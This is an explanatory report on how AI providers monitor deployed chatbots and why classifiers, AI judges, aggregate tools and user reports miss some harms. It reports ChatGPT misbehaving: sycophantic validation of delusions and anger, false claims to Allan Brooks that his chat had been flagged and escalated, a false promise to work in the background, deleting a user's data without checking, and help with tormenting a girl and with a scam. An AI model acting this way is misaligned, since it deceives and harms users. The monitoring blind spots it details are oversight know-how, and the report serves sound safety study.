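# Harms that usage monitoring of deployed AI models fails to detect

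## How providers monitor the use of their models

Usage monitoring is how an AI provider learns about its model's effects once people are using it. The provider is the organisation that runs the model and holds its logs, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. Its information comes from the traffic on its own service (what people type and what the model answers), user feedback, and reports of abuse. Providers also test their models before release, but monitoring can detect some problems that tests miss, because tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use and a model can give different answers to the same request.

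Providers built most of these monitoring systems to catch misuse such as spam, fraud, malware and threats of violence. The systems miss other harms, often because of limits in how monitoring works that better software and more staff would not remove.

### From a message to a ban

A man who has lost his job might spend an evening complaining to a chatbot about his former manager, and then ask when the office car park empties.

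His message first goes through a classifier, an automated test that labels a message, conversation or account as showing some kind of content or behaviour. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes its classifiers as Claude models that staff have prompted or fine-tuned (trained further) to detect specific types of policy violation. Several run at once during the conversation. OpenAI similarly uses real-time classifiers for text, images and audio, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Both companies also use hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material.

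A positive result can change the answer before the user sees it. If a classifier flags a user as probably seeking malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives with the user's message, and in a few cases it blocks the answer entirely. But classifiers make mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

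A question about a car park would probably not be flagged on its own, and it shouldn't be, since delivery drivers ask such questions too. The same question is more worrying when it follows an hour of anger at a named person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says of violence in general that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several conversations, is worrying. Providers therefore also look at whole accounts.

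*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes one monitoring method, which Anthropic used for a newly released version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing a page or from someone running a click farm to defraud advertisers, and a single click isn't enough to tell which. The team therefore had a model summarise each interaction in a few hundred tokens (word fragments), then summarise hundreds of those summaries together, usually all from one user, and sort the result into tiers of harm. Staff reviewed the worrying cases, starting from interactions that the summary cited. Raters judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Those figures are for a Claude model from 2024. The team found the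 account-level summaries harder to score, though reviewers thought them reliable.

If the man's account does get flagged, trained staff at OpenAI read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in his behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case up for closer review. If the violation is serious, OpenAI bans him and may also ban his other accounts, though he can appeal. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the level of risk, and notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. It has since added notifications that may alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

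These accounts come from the companies themselves and describe how monitoring is designed to work. Neither OpenAI's account nor Anthropic's includes the number of reviewers or the share of flags that a person reads. Under this design, people read mostly what software has already selected, because human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at this scale, according to Sumers and colleagues. A conversation that triggers no automated check will, in all likelihood, never be read by a person at the provider.

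### The slower channels

Other sources of information take days or months to produce anything useful. The simplest is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to an answer. They cost little to run, but they record whether users liked the answer, which is a poor guide to whether it helped them. In spring 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. By OpenAI's own account, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A user whose anger the model has just endorsed has no obvious reason to press thumbs-down. OpenAI had not caught the problem before launch and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

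Abuse reports come from users, from victims who may never have used the model, and from outsiders such as security researchers. Threat investigations start with a suspected abuser. Investigators at Anthropic compare an account's activity with typical use, looking for signs such as sudden spikes, and check their findings against outside data. They also watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums where abusers might gather. These investigations focus on the worst cases and can find things the classifiers missed, but only if there is an adversary to investigate, which there isn't when a user slowly comes to depend on a chatbot.

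The last channel is aggregate analysis, which asks what people in general are doing with a model. The best-documented tool for it is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, compare to Google Trends: it shows patterns across millions of conversations without anyone having to read them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, sets out the steps:

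1. A model extracts a short description from each conversation, typically of what the user asked for, under instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters, and each cluster gets a summary.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or users. Fifty conversations is one example of a cut-off.
4. A second model grades each summary for privacy, from 1 (it contains names, locations or the like) to 5 (only general details).

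The original system then arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, where staff can browse the topics and see the size of each. Clio searches for patterns across many users, while hierarchical summarisation searches one user's activity for harm.

The privacy protection makes rare harms harder to detect. If thirty people in a large sample had the same strange and dangerous kind of conversation, a minimum cluster size of fifty would remove their cluster, or the clustering would merge their conversations into a larger, more general topic. Either way, nobody at the provider would see them as a separate group on the map.

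OpenAI goes further by having AI judges read conversations for signs that the model behaved badly. It reports that the judges diagnose problems across millions of conversations, including problems that users complained about, problems revealed only by a shift in the user's tone, and some that users apparently did not notice. This considerably widens the range of harms that OpenAI can detect, but the judges can only use what is in the conversations.

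### What counts as monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of the field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers, expanded from an initial set of 23, and on three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 attendees from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 people from companies, universities and testing organisations. Two reviewers then sorted the attendees' statements by theme. The survey is a good record of what practitioners worry about, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails.

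Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What it asks about a deployed system |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? |
| Operational | Does it give consistent service across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good? |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? |
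| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

Most of the usage monitoring described above falls under security, and some falls under human factors and compliance. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues suggest may be because researchers have neglected the subject.

The survey limits its scope "for tractability" to practices that measure an AI system and the components it directly interacts with. It excludes "societal indicators, broader economic trends, or diffusion of AI models". Even its large-scale category therefore covers only properties of the system that have wide effects. A provider that tracked how often its model flatters people would be doing large-scale impact monitoring in this sense, but a study of whether teenagers as a group had grown lonelier since chatbots arrived would be out of scope.

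That is a reasonable way to keep a survey manageable, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge its limitations. They cite the Clio team's caution that chat data do not let anyone "directly observe the full societal effects of AI system use". They also report that attendees raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Traffic logs are the easiest data for a provider to get.

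### What a harm needs in order to show up

For a harm to show up in traffic, four conditions have to hold together.

Usage monitoring relies on harm leaving a trace in the logs. A typed threat leaves one, but a bad decision that someone makes a week after reading the model's advice may not. The trace can also be incomplete when people use the model through a deployer, an organisation that builds a provider's model into its own product or decisions. The provider then receives requests from the deployer's software and may not know which person is behind them. Anthropic suggests that deployers consider assigning IDs to their users so that someone can trace abuse to an individual.

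To detect a harm, a provider must be able to recognise signs of it in the unit being examined, such as a single conversation. A single click doesn't reveal a click farm. A crisis that unfolds over several chats is hard to see if each chat starts without context from earlier ones, so OpenAI built safety summaries that carry relevant context from one conversation to the next. In internal tests, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These figures measure the model's responses rather than detection by monitoring, but they suggest how much can be missed when each conversation is considered alone.

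Monitoring usually detects a harm only if someone has defined a category for it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and had not yet begun to search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. The evidence was in the company's own logs. Open-ended instructions reduce the need for a defined category a little. The summariser that Sumers and colleagues used flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms did not explicitly cover. But they had told it to flag anything overtly harmful, and these attempts were very overt.

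**Harmful cases must be frequent enough to stand out from classifier errors.** Every classifier wrongly flags some innocent conversations, and a handful of real cases can go unnoticed among the false alarms.

Detecting a harm requires all four, so one failure is enough to hide it. For example, even a perfect classifier for distress cannot detect it in conversations that the provider never logs.

User reports can get around some of this, since a person can complain about something that no classifier covers. But a report also requires the victim to notice the harm, blame the model for it, and be able and willing to tell the provider. OpenAI's AI judges found problems that users apparently had not noticed. As for willingness, one workshop attendee told Rao and colleagues that people either ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy.

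Users who notice a harm may try to report it in the chat itself, which is not a reporting channel. Over nearly a month of conversations in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realised what had happened, he wrote in the chat that someone needed to report this to OpenAI at once. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), based on a review of the full transcript of over a million words, reports that ChatGPT promised to escalate the conversation for internal review and, when Brooks doubted it, insisted that his distress had already triggered a critical flag. Adler describes these promises as false.

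### Undetected harms and neglected flags

Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Software could therefore detect the pattern, but a classifier is of little use unless the provider runs it on live traffic and somebody acts on the output. Public argument about AI companies tends to conflate failing to detect a harm with doing too little, or acting too late, after software or staff flag it. More reviewers, a lower threshold for calling the police or a legal duty to report can help when flags are neglected, but not when a harm was never flagged. The rest of this report covers undetected harm.

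Most press coverage has been about flagged conversations that providers neglected. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. OpenAI had written in August 2025 that a "small team" reviewed users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. Such a backlog comes from a lack of capacity, which more money can at least partly fix.

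Detection worked in the most serious case, the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the authorities, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account eight months earlier, as Bond (2026) recounts in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, and the company closed it without telling the police. OpenAI said the account did not meet its threshold of a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm, according to The Standard, which also cites a *Wall Street Journal* finding that about a dozen employees had debated what to do. Later that month, the company said that under its recent policy changes it would have sent the messages to police. Lawsuits now allege that its public affairs executives overruled a recommendation from its own investigators to alert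 the police, which OpenAI denies.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a monitoring system failed to detect a harm or detected it but failed to pass on the alert. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that promised notifications had not reached families. The classifier may have detected nothing, or a flag may have stalled before it reached a reviewer or a parent, and only the provider's records can show which happened.

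The Tumbler Ridge case involved both failures. After the ban, the user opened a second ChatGPT account and kept talking to the model. OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the shooting, so it had no chance to decide whether to report those later conversations to the police.

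## Harms that monitoring was not set to look for

The simplest reason monitoring misses a harm is that nobody set up a test for it. A classifier checks for one thing, which its designers choose in advance. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), its study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), OpenAI built 25 classifiers, each aimed at one emotional cue such as loneliness or possible dependence on the model. One of them, "Pet Name", has a language model classify a conversation as yes, no or unsure. A "no" means only that the model found no pet names, even if the user were handing their savings to a swindler in the same conversation.

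Classifiers trained on labelled examples have the same limit, because they learn what the labellers counted as harmful. They also catch some related cases by accident. A self-harm classifier will probably flag a few people who are losing touch with reality, if they happen to talk about dying. But a delusion that makes someone feel wonderful shows none of the signs that classifier learned to detect.

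### ChatGPT in early 2025

In the best-documented example, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation while some ChatGPT users were losing touch with reality. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for its article on this.

People at OpenAI had thought about this kind of harm years before. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on the company's language model, and Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In autumn 2024 OpenAI and MIT analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. The heaviest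 users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this could be partly because lonely people use chatbots more. The researchers posted the findings online in March 2025.

That same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received many odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few deputies to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails brought the new behaviour to the company's attention. OpenAI already held the conversations, but one of the first warnings came from these emails.

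The sycophantic update of April 2025 showed the same gap in a different set of measurements. OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which flattery can raise. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy, even though its own rules for the model discouraged it. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was under way but was not yet part of the release process.

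Users complained at once about the absurd flattery, and by Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. But it went back to a late March version that Altman also counted among the "too sycophant-y" ones. ChatGPT went on agreeing with some people for many hours a day through the spring and summer, and far fewer users seem to have objected to that. Counting only the cases its reporters could find, the Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died.

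OpenAI changed its monitoring and testing in stages. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less. Later that month it wrote that its first safeguards had prioritised acute self-harm over other kinds of distress. It gave the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and cheerfully says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not detect the danger, and might encourage the idea by responding with curiosity. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3 update meant to fix such failures. On October 27, about seven months after the strange emails, the company announced that it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. By late November, according to the Times, it was also searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm.

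Once OpenAI had defined these categories, it could estimate how many users fell into each. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some overlap. OpenAI made these estimates after it released GPT-5, so they don't measure how many people showed these signs that spring.

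OpenAI's estimates also depend heavily on how it defined its categories. A Georgetown Law critique (2025) pointed out that the company did not describe its method in detail or commit to regular updates. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That range covers people who might be vulnerable, whether or not they showed any sign of it to ChatGPT that week, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.07%. It does suggest that a category restricted to emergencies leaves out many people whom a sycophantic model could affect.

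### Categories that existed but were not in use

The Times account needs qualifying for suicide. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. His parents allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. If that is right, the software had a category for self-harm and was applying it in real time, although the investigators were not searching for such cases. His case would then be closer to the neglected flags described earlier than to a harm with no category. Delusion and mania are better examples of the latter.

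Tools that could detect excessive validation already existed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran the company's safety classifiers, which came from the MIT study, on Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the classifiers could detect the excessive validation but that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

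It is hard to say how much the classifiers would have helped on live traffic. A sycophantic model agrees with nearly everyone, so the classifiers may also flag many harmless chats. An 85% rate for one man means little without the rate for ordinary users.

Brooks also wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the chat. According to Adler, the replies were mostly generic or irrelevant. Staff offered advice on personalisation settings and did not pass the case to the safety team. They may simply have been overworked, but people who sort complaints also use categories, and there may not have been one for a chatbot convincing a user of something false.

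Providers could define many more categories of harm, but each one takes work. OpenAI's procedure is to map the types of harm, measure them, check the definitions with outside experts, retrain the model and measure again. Clinicians who rated the model's replies in these sensitive areas still agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Providers therefore have to choose which harms to define first, and will tend to choose those that the law requires them to find or that have already caused a scandal.

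### One message, one conversation, several months

A classifier built to detect the right category of harm can still miss it by examining too little of the record at once. Suppose software scores each message for risk from 0 to 1 and flags any that score 0.8 or higher. A conversation of forty messages that each score 0.3 would not be flagged, even if it would alarm someone who read the whole thing. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would flag a vast number of harmless conversations, and adding up the scores in each conversation would mostly flag long conversations.

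Raine's parents allege that an image in his final conversation with ChatGPT scored 0% for self-harm risk on OpenAI's moderation tool, Courthouse News reports. By then, they say, ChatGPT had months of context, including 42 earlier discussions of the same method of suicide. A score of 0% is plausible for a tool that assesses only a picture of an object, but a person who knew the history would have understood the picture immediately.

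Examining whole conversations helps, and the 25 emotional-cue classifiers do this. But people start new chats, and the pattern may only exist across several of them.

OpenAI uses the safety summaries mentioned earlier for this, which it introduced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier conversations that contain something relevant to a serious risk. ChatGPT can then use the notes in a later conversation, where it might refuse a detail or try to calm the user down. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation.

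The company tested this work on conversations that imitate high-risk situations:

| Where the risk emerged | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement in safe responses | 16% improvement |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These are sizeable gains, but OpenAI gives no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes.

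Safety summaries lengthen the record that the model can take into account, but only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The model writes a note when an earlier conversation contains a recognised sign of one of these. A user who grows a little more dependent on ChatGPT each week, without mentioning death or violence, would probably never generate one. And because the notes expire, a pattern that takes many months to form could outlast them. (OpenAI does not say how long it keeps them.)

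Very slow harms may show up only in an account's totals. In the MIT study, the worst outcomes were associated with heavier use, and a provider can't tell from a single conversation that someone has been talking to a chatbot for hours every day for months. It could easily add up the hours. The safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, according to excerpts from the Times article on the MIT Media Lab's website. The idea lapsed for months, until reports came in of how badly some users had fared. The sceptics had a point about the evidence, but a reminder to take a break takes so little effort that it is worth trying even on weak evidence.

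### Searching without a list

All of this assumes that someone must name a harm before the search for it begins. A capable enough model could instead read conversations and report whatever looks wrong. Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by topic, already works without a list of harms, but topics are too coarse to identify harms reliably. For example, Clio would probably have grouped Brooks's conversation with others about mathematics.

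*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes the more direct method behind OpenAI's AI judges, which are reasoning models. The company tried it on past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The judges first look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. They then consider whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change, and explain what went wrong with quotations as evidence. Models then cluster these explanations to find common themes.

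Conversations with worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Some of the problems would have been hard to list in advance. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user lost all their data. Another user waited hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could not do.

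The judges also identified known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversation text alone. They found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o, for example, which matched complaints that it had become less warm. This is decent evidence that the judges respond to real differences, though recovering a known difference is easier than correctly identifying an unknown one.

Sheahan compared three OpenAI models as judges on a test set that mixed real traffic with deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The more capable models did better. GPT-5 ranked first, o3 second and o1 third, both in matching human experts' severity ratings and in F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real problems that are flagged. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not good enough for this kind of auditing. The test set contained far more bad behaviour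 than normal traffic does, so a larger share of flags would be false alarms in live use.

The method's weakness is its first step, which selects only conversations in which mood worsens. If that happened in 100 of every 1,000 conversations, and 4% of those contained a violation compared with 2% of the rest, the search would cover 4 violations and miss 18. The 100 is invented, since Sheahan does not report the real share, but with a ratio of only two to one, mood would have to worsen in a third of all conversations for the search to cover even half of the violations. This may not matter much for discovering new kinds of problem, because a few examples are enough to reveal a theme. It matters a great deal if the missed conversations contain different kinds of harm, and they probably do. The people who emailed Altman in March 2025, for example, were delighted with ChatGPT, and this search would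 skip the conversations of harmed users who are satisfied.

In two of Sheahan's examples, detection depended on the user's apparent mood. In one, ChatGPT helped a user who was trying to make a girl cry, with escalating tactics. The judges found the conversation because the user became anxious about getting a reply from her. In the other, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan calls this one "a fortunate catch". The judges found it because the pleas for money looked like emotional distress on the user's part, and they would have missed a calmer scammer.

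### How much failure leaves the user calm

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often AI conversations go wrong without the user complaining. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model identified some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of these failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was plainly visible, and the rest were mixed.

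The 79% probably overstates what Sheahan's judges would miss. Most WildChat conversations have only one request and one answer, so the user never had a chance to object. Among conversations with more than one exchange, the invisible share falls to 50%. Sheahan's judges also respond to subtle shifts in tone, which can occur without an overt complaint. Most of these failures, such as answers that missed what the user wanted and chats that ended abruptly, are not serious harms. The most important type here is what Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, where the model is wrong but sounds certain and the user believes it.

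Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single requests to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They add that most of the remaining failures are still invisible, but there was no user to react to the new answers, so most failures would probably have been invisible anyway.

Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where many users are experts and it is usually obvious when code doesn't work. Investigators who start from complaints will therefore learn a lot about bad code and less about subjects where users can't check the answer.

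### Dropping the mood filter

The obvious fix is to have models examine a random sample of conversations, whatever the user's mood, which is roughly what Potts and Sudhof did. Their annotators tagged each conversation using 50 signals for the AI's behaviour and 13 for the user's, then sorted the failures into eight types using only a short report of those tags. Two models agreed on 94% of the basic failure labels with this method, but both worked from the same report, so their agreement doesn't prove that the report was right.

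This method does use a list, but the researchers drew it up after reading real conversations. The list includes a catch-all type for failures with no recognisable signal, and only 10 conversations ended up in it. Potts and Sudhof take this as a hint that they have few blind spots. A weaker conclusion seems safer, because any failure the annotator missed would be recorded as no failure instead of going into the catch-all.

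*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) goes further in avoiding a fixed list. A model reads one session at a time, extracts the incidents and names each distinct way the system failed. A second step merges the names into a final set, treating two names as the same failure if a single concrete safeguard would detect or prevent both. This rule is practical because each category corresponds to a safeguard an engineer could build. The method is for testing before release, but a provider could apply both steps to its logs. Because the model reads one session at a time, the method would have the same difficulty as any conversation-level classifier in detecting a harm that builds up over months.

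Open-ended search also depends on the judge knowing more than the model it is judging. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their annotators may have succeeded partly because they were much more capable than the 2023 and 2024 models whose answers they labelled. A provider monitoring its newest model lacks this advantage unless it keeps a stronger one in reserve. If the judge has the same wrong information as the model about a drug dose or a point of law, it will not flag a confident wrong answer that the user accepted gratefully.

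## Harms that users do not report

A user's complaint can reveal a harm that the provider never defined and that its AI judges would miss. Complaints are also easy to count, but the count is an unreliable measure of harm, because several things have to happen before anyone complains, and any of them can change while the harm stays the same.

### From harm to report

The number of harms that users report can be written as a product:

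reported harm = true harm × P(noticed) × P(blamed on the model) × P(reported)

Each probability is conditional on the previous step. P(blamed on the model) is the share of noticed harms that people attribute to the model, and P(reported) is the share of attributed harms that they tell the provider about.

Suppose 10,000 people lose money in a year because they followed a chatbot's wrong advice about tax. Half of them notice the loss. Of those 5,000, 40% blame the chatbot and the others blame themselves or the tax office. Of the 2,000 who blame the chatbot, 30% tell the provider, so it hears from 600 people, or 6% of those harmed.

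The next year the provider adds a prominent reporting button, and 60% of those who blame the chatbot now use it. The provider receives 1,200 reports, from 12% of the people who lost money. Reports have doubled, although the same number of people lost money as the year before. Reports can also stay flat while harm grows. If the number of people who lose money instead doubles to 20,000, and the share who report it among those who blame the chatbot falls from 30% to 15%, the provider still receives 600 reports.

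A better report button only raises the chance that people who have noticed a harm and attributed it to the chatbot will report it. If half of the victims never notice the harm, at most half can report it, however easy reporting is. Press coverage mostly changes the chance that people attribute a harm to the chatbot. Someone who had put a strange few weeks down to stress may read about chatbots and delusions and decide that the chatbot was responsible. Reports would then rise because of harm that happened long before the coverage.

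Comparisons between companies have the same problem. A provider with a good complaints form will look worse than an equally harmful competitor that hides its form, which discourages providers from building good forms.

Real counts include some mistaken reports, in which someone blames the model for something it didn't cause, but the formula leaves these out. The formula also assumes that the victim can reach the provider, but people harmed by someone else's use of a model often can't.

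### How large the gap is for medicines

Estimating these probabilities requires a count of the harm that doesn't depend on reports. AI providers rarely have one, but medical researchers sometimes do. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of approved medicines for harm, relies heavily on spontaneous reports, which people submit voluntarily when they suspect a drug caused harm. Researchers can intensively examine the patients of a hospital or general practice, find the adverse reactions themselves, and calculate the under-reporting rate, which is the share of those reactions that nobody reported.

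*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 such studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?* In a typical study, about 6% of reactions were reported, the same rate the tax example started with.

Even serious drug reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, and it is hard to overlook. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that only 4% of 674 cases in Canada over six years reached the national monitoring programme. Reporting was much higher at an Australian centre cited in the same review, where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report.

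These figures make it hard to correct for under-reporting with a single multiplier. The number of reports would have to be multiplied by 25 to estimate the number of cases in the Canadian study, but by only 1.4 in the Australian one. The median reporting rate gives a multiplier of about 17, which would be badly wrong for both.

Trends in reporting are also hard to interpret. Reports of serious drug reactions submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, growing four times faster than outpatient prescriptions, so increased prescribing can't explain all of the rise. The rest could be because treatment had become more dangerous or because people had become more willing to report, and it isn't possible to tell which from the counts alone.

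Clinicians give fairly ordinary reasons for not reporting adverse drug reactions. They don't know what they are supposed to report, or never get round to it. They worry about looking foolish for reporting a suspicion, assume that everyone already knows about the reaction, think it too trivial, or aren't sure that the drug caused it. Most of these reasons affect the last probability in the formula, while uncertainty about the cause affects the one before it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that found professionals' knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to under-reporting.

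People can't explain why they failed to report a harm they never recognised. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives* describes a survey of 132 Finnish health professionals, of whom 82 (62%) said they had always reported suspected reactions. But 43 of them had never reported anything, because they had never recognised a suspected reaction. Among the other 89 respondents, 50 (56%) had left at least one suspected reaction unreported. Some of the 43 may have jobs in which they rarely see reactions, but others have probably seen some and mistaken them for something else.

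Doctors are trained in what drugs can do, have an official form to fill in, and often see the patient again. Chatbot users have none of these advantages. A reporting rate of 6% is therefore probably too high an estimate for harms that build up quietly, though it may be too low for obvious and infuriating ones, such as a deleted spreadsheet.

### Instagram's surveys and its reports

Social media companies can count harm independently by surveying their users. Arturo Bejar led the engineering teams responsible for user safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. In October 2021 he emailed chief executive Mark Zuckerberg about the gap between the harm users described and the harm the company dealt with. His *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023) includes the email.

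According to the email, 51% of Instagram users said they had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days. Of those, 1% reported it, and Instagram took the content down in 2% of the reported cases. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad or harmful experience in a week, 51 would report it, and about one would get the content removed.

The 1% is even lower than the 6% for medicines, but it doesn't mean that 99% of serious harm went unreported. The 51% closely matches the main result of Instagram's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey, which asked each person about five issues chosen at random from a list of 22. These included bullying and unwanted sexual advances, but also seeing too many ads and having the app crash. Few people would file a report about an ad. But a survey counts only harms that people noticed, so the reported share of all harm could be below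 1%.

Survey results can also be misstated. Bejar's email said that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the past week and that 21.8% had been bullied. He explains in his notes that these were percentages of the teenagers who had had some bad experience, not of all teenagers. The corrected figures, 13.0% and 10.8%, are about half as large but still very large compared with the number of reports.

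Instead of reporting, people most often blocked or muted the account, and the next most common response was to close Instagram. A block appears in the logs, but the reason for it is unclear. Bejar (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* that someone may block a friend who is being annoying for a day, or may be trying to keep away a predator.

The reporting forms also didn't fit what was happening to people. Bejar's 16-year-old daughter posted about cars on Instagram, and someone commented that she should get back to the kitchen. The comment upset her badly but was nowhere near breaking the rules. During his first period at Facebook, his team found that well over 90% of the issues people reported did not violate company policy. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to an outside observer,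 so a classifier trained on rule violations would miss those cases too.

His team got very different results by changing the questions. Of the 13- and 14-year-olds who used its first tool for bullying and harassment, 11% completed it. The team rewrote the tool in language that teenagers had helped to develop, asking what was happening, what they felt and how strongly. The final version had more steps and covered more kinds of problem, and 82% completed it. Completion can therefore rise more than sevenfold without any increase in bullying or harassment.

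Better questions can also reduce the number of reports that need review. This happened when the team let teenagers just say that someone was being annoying. A manager who saw only the review queue might have concluded that behaviour had improved.

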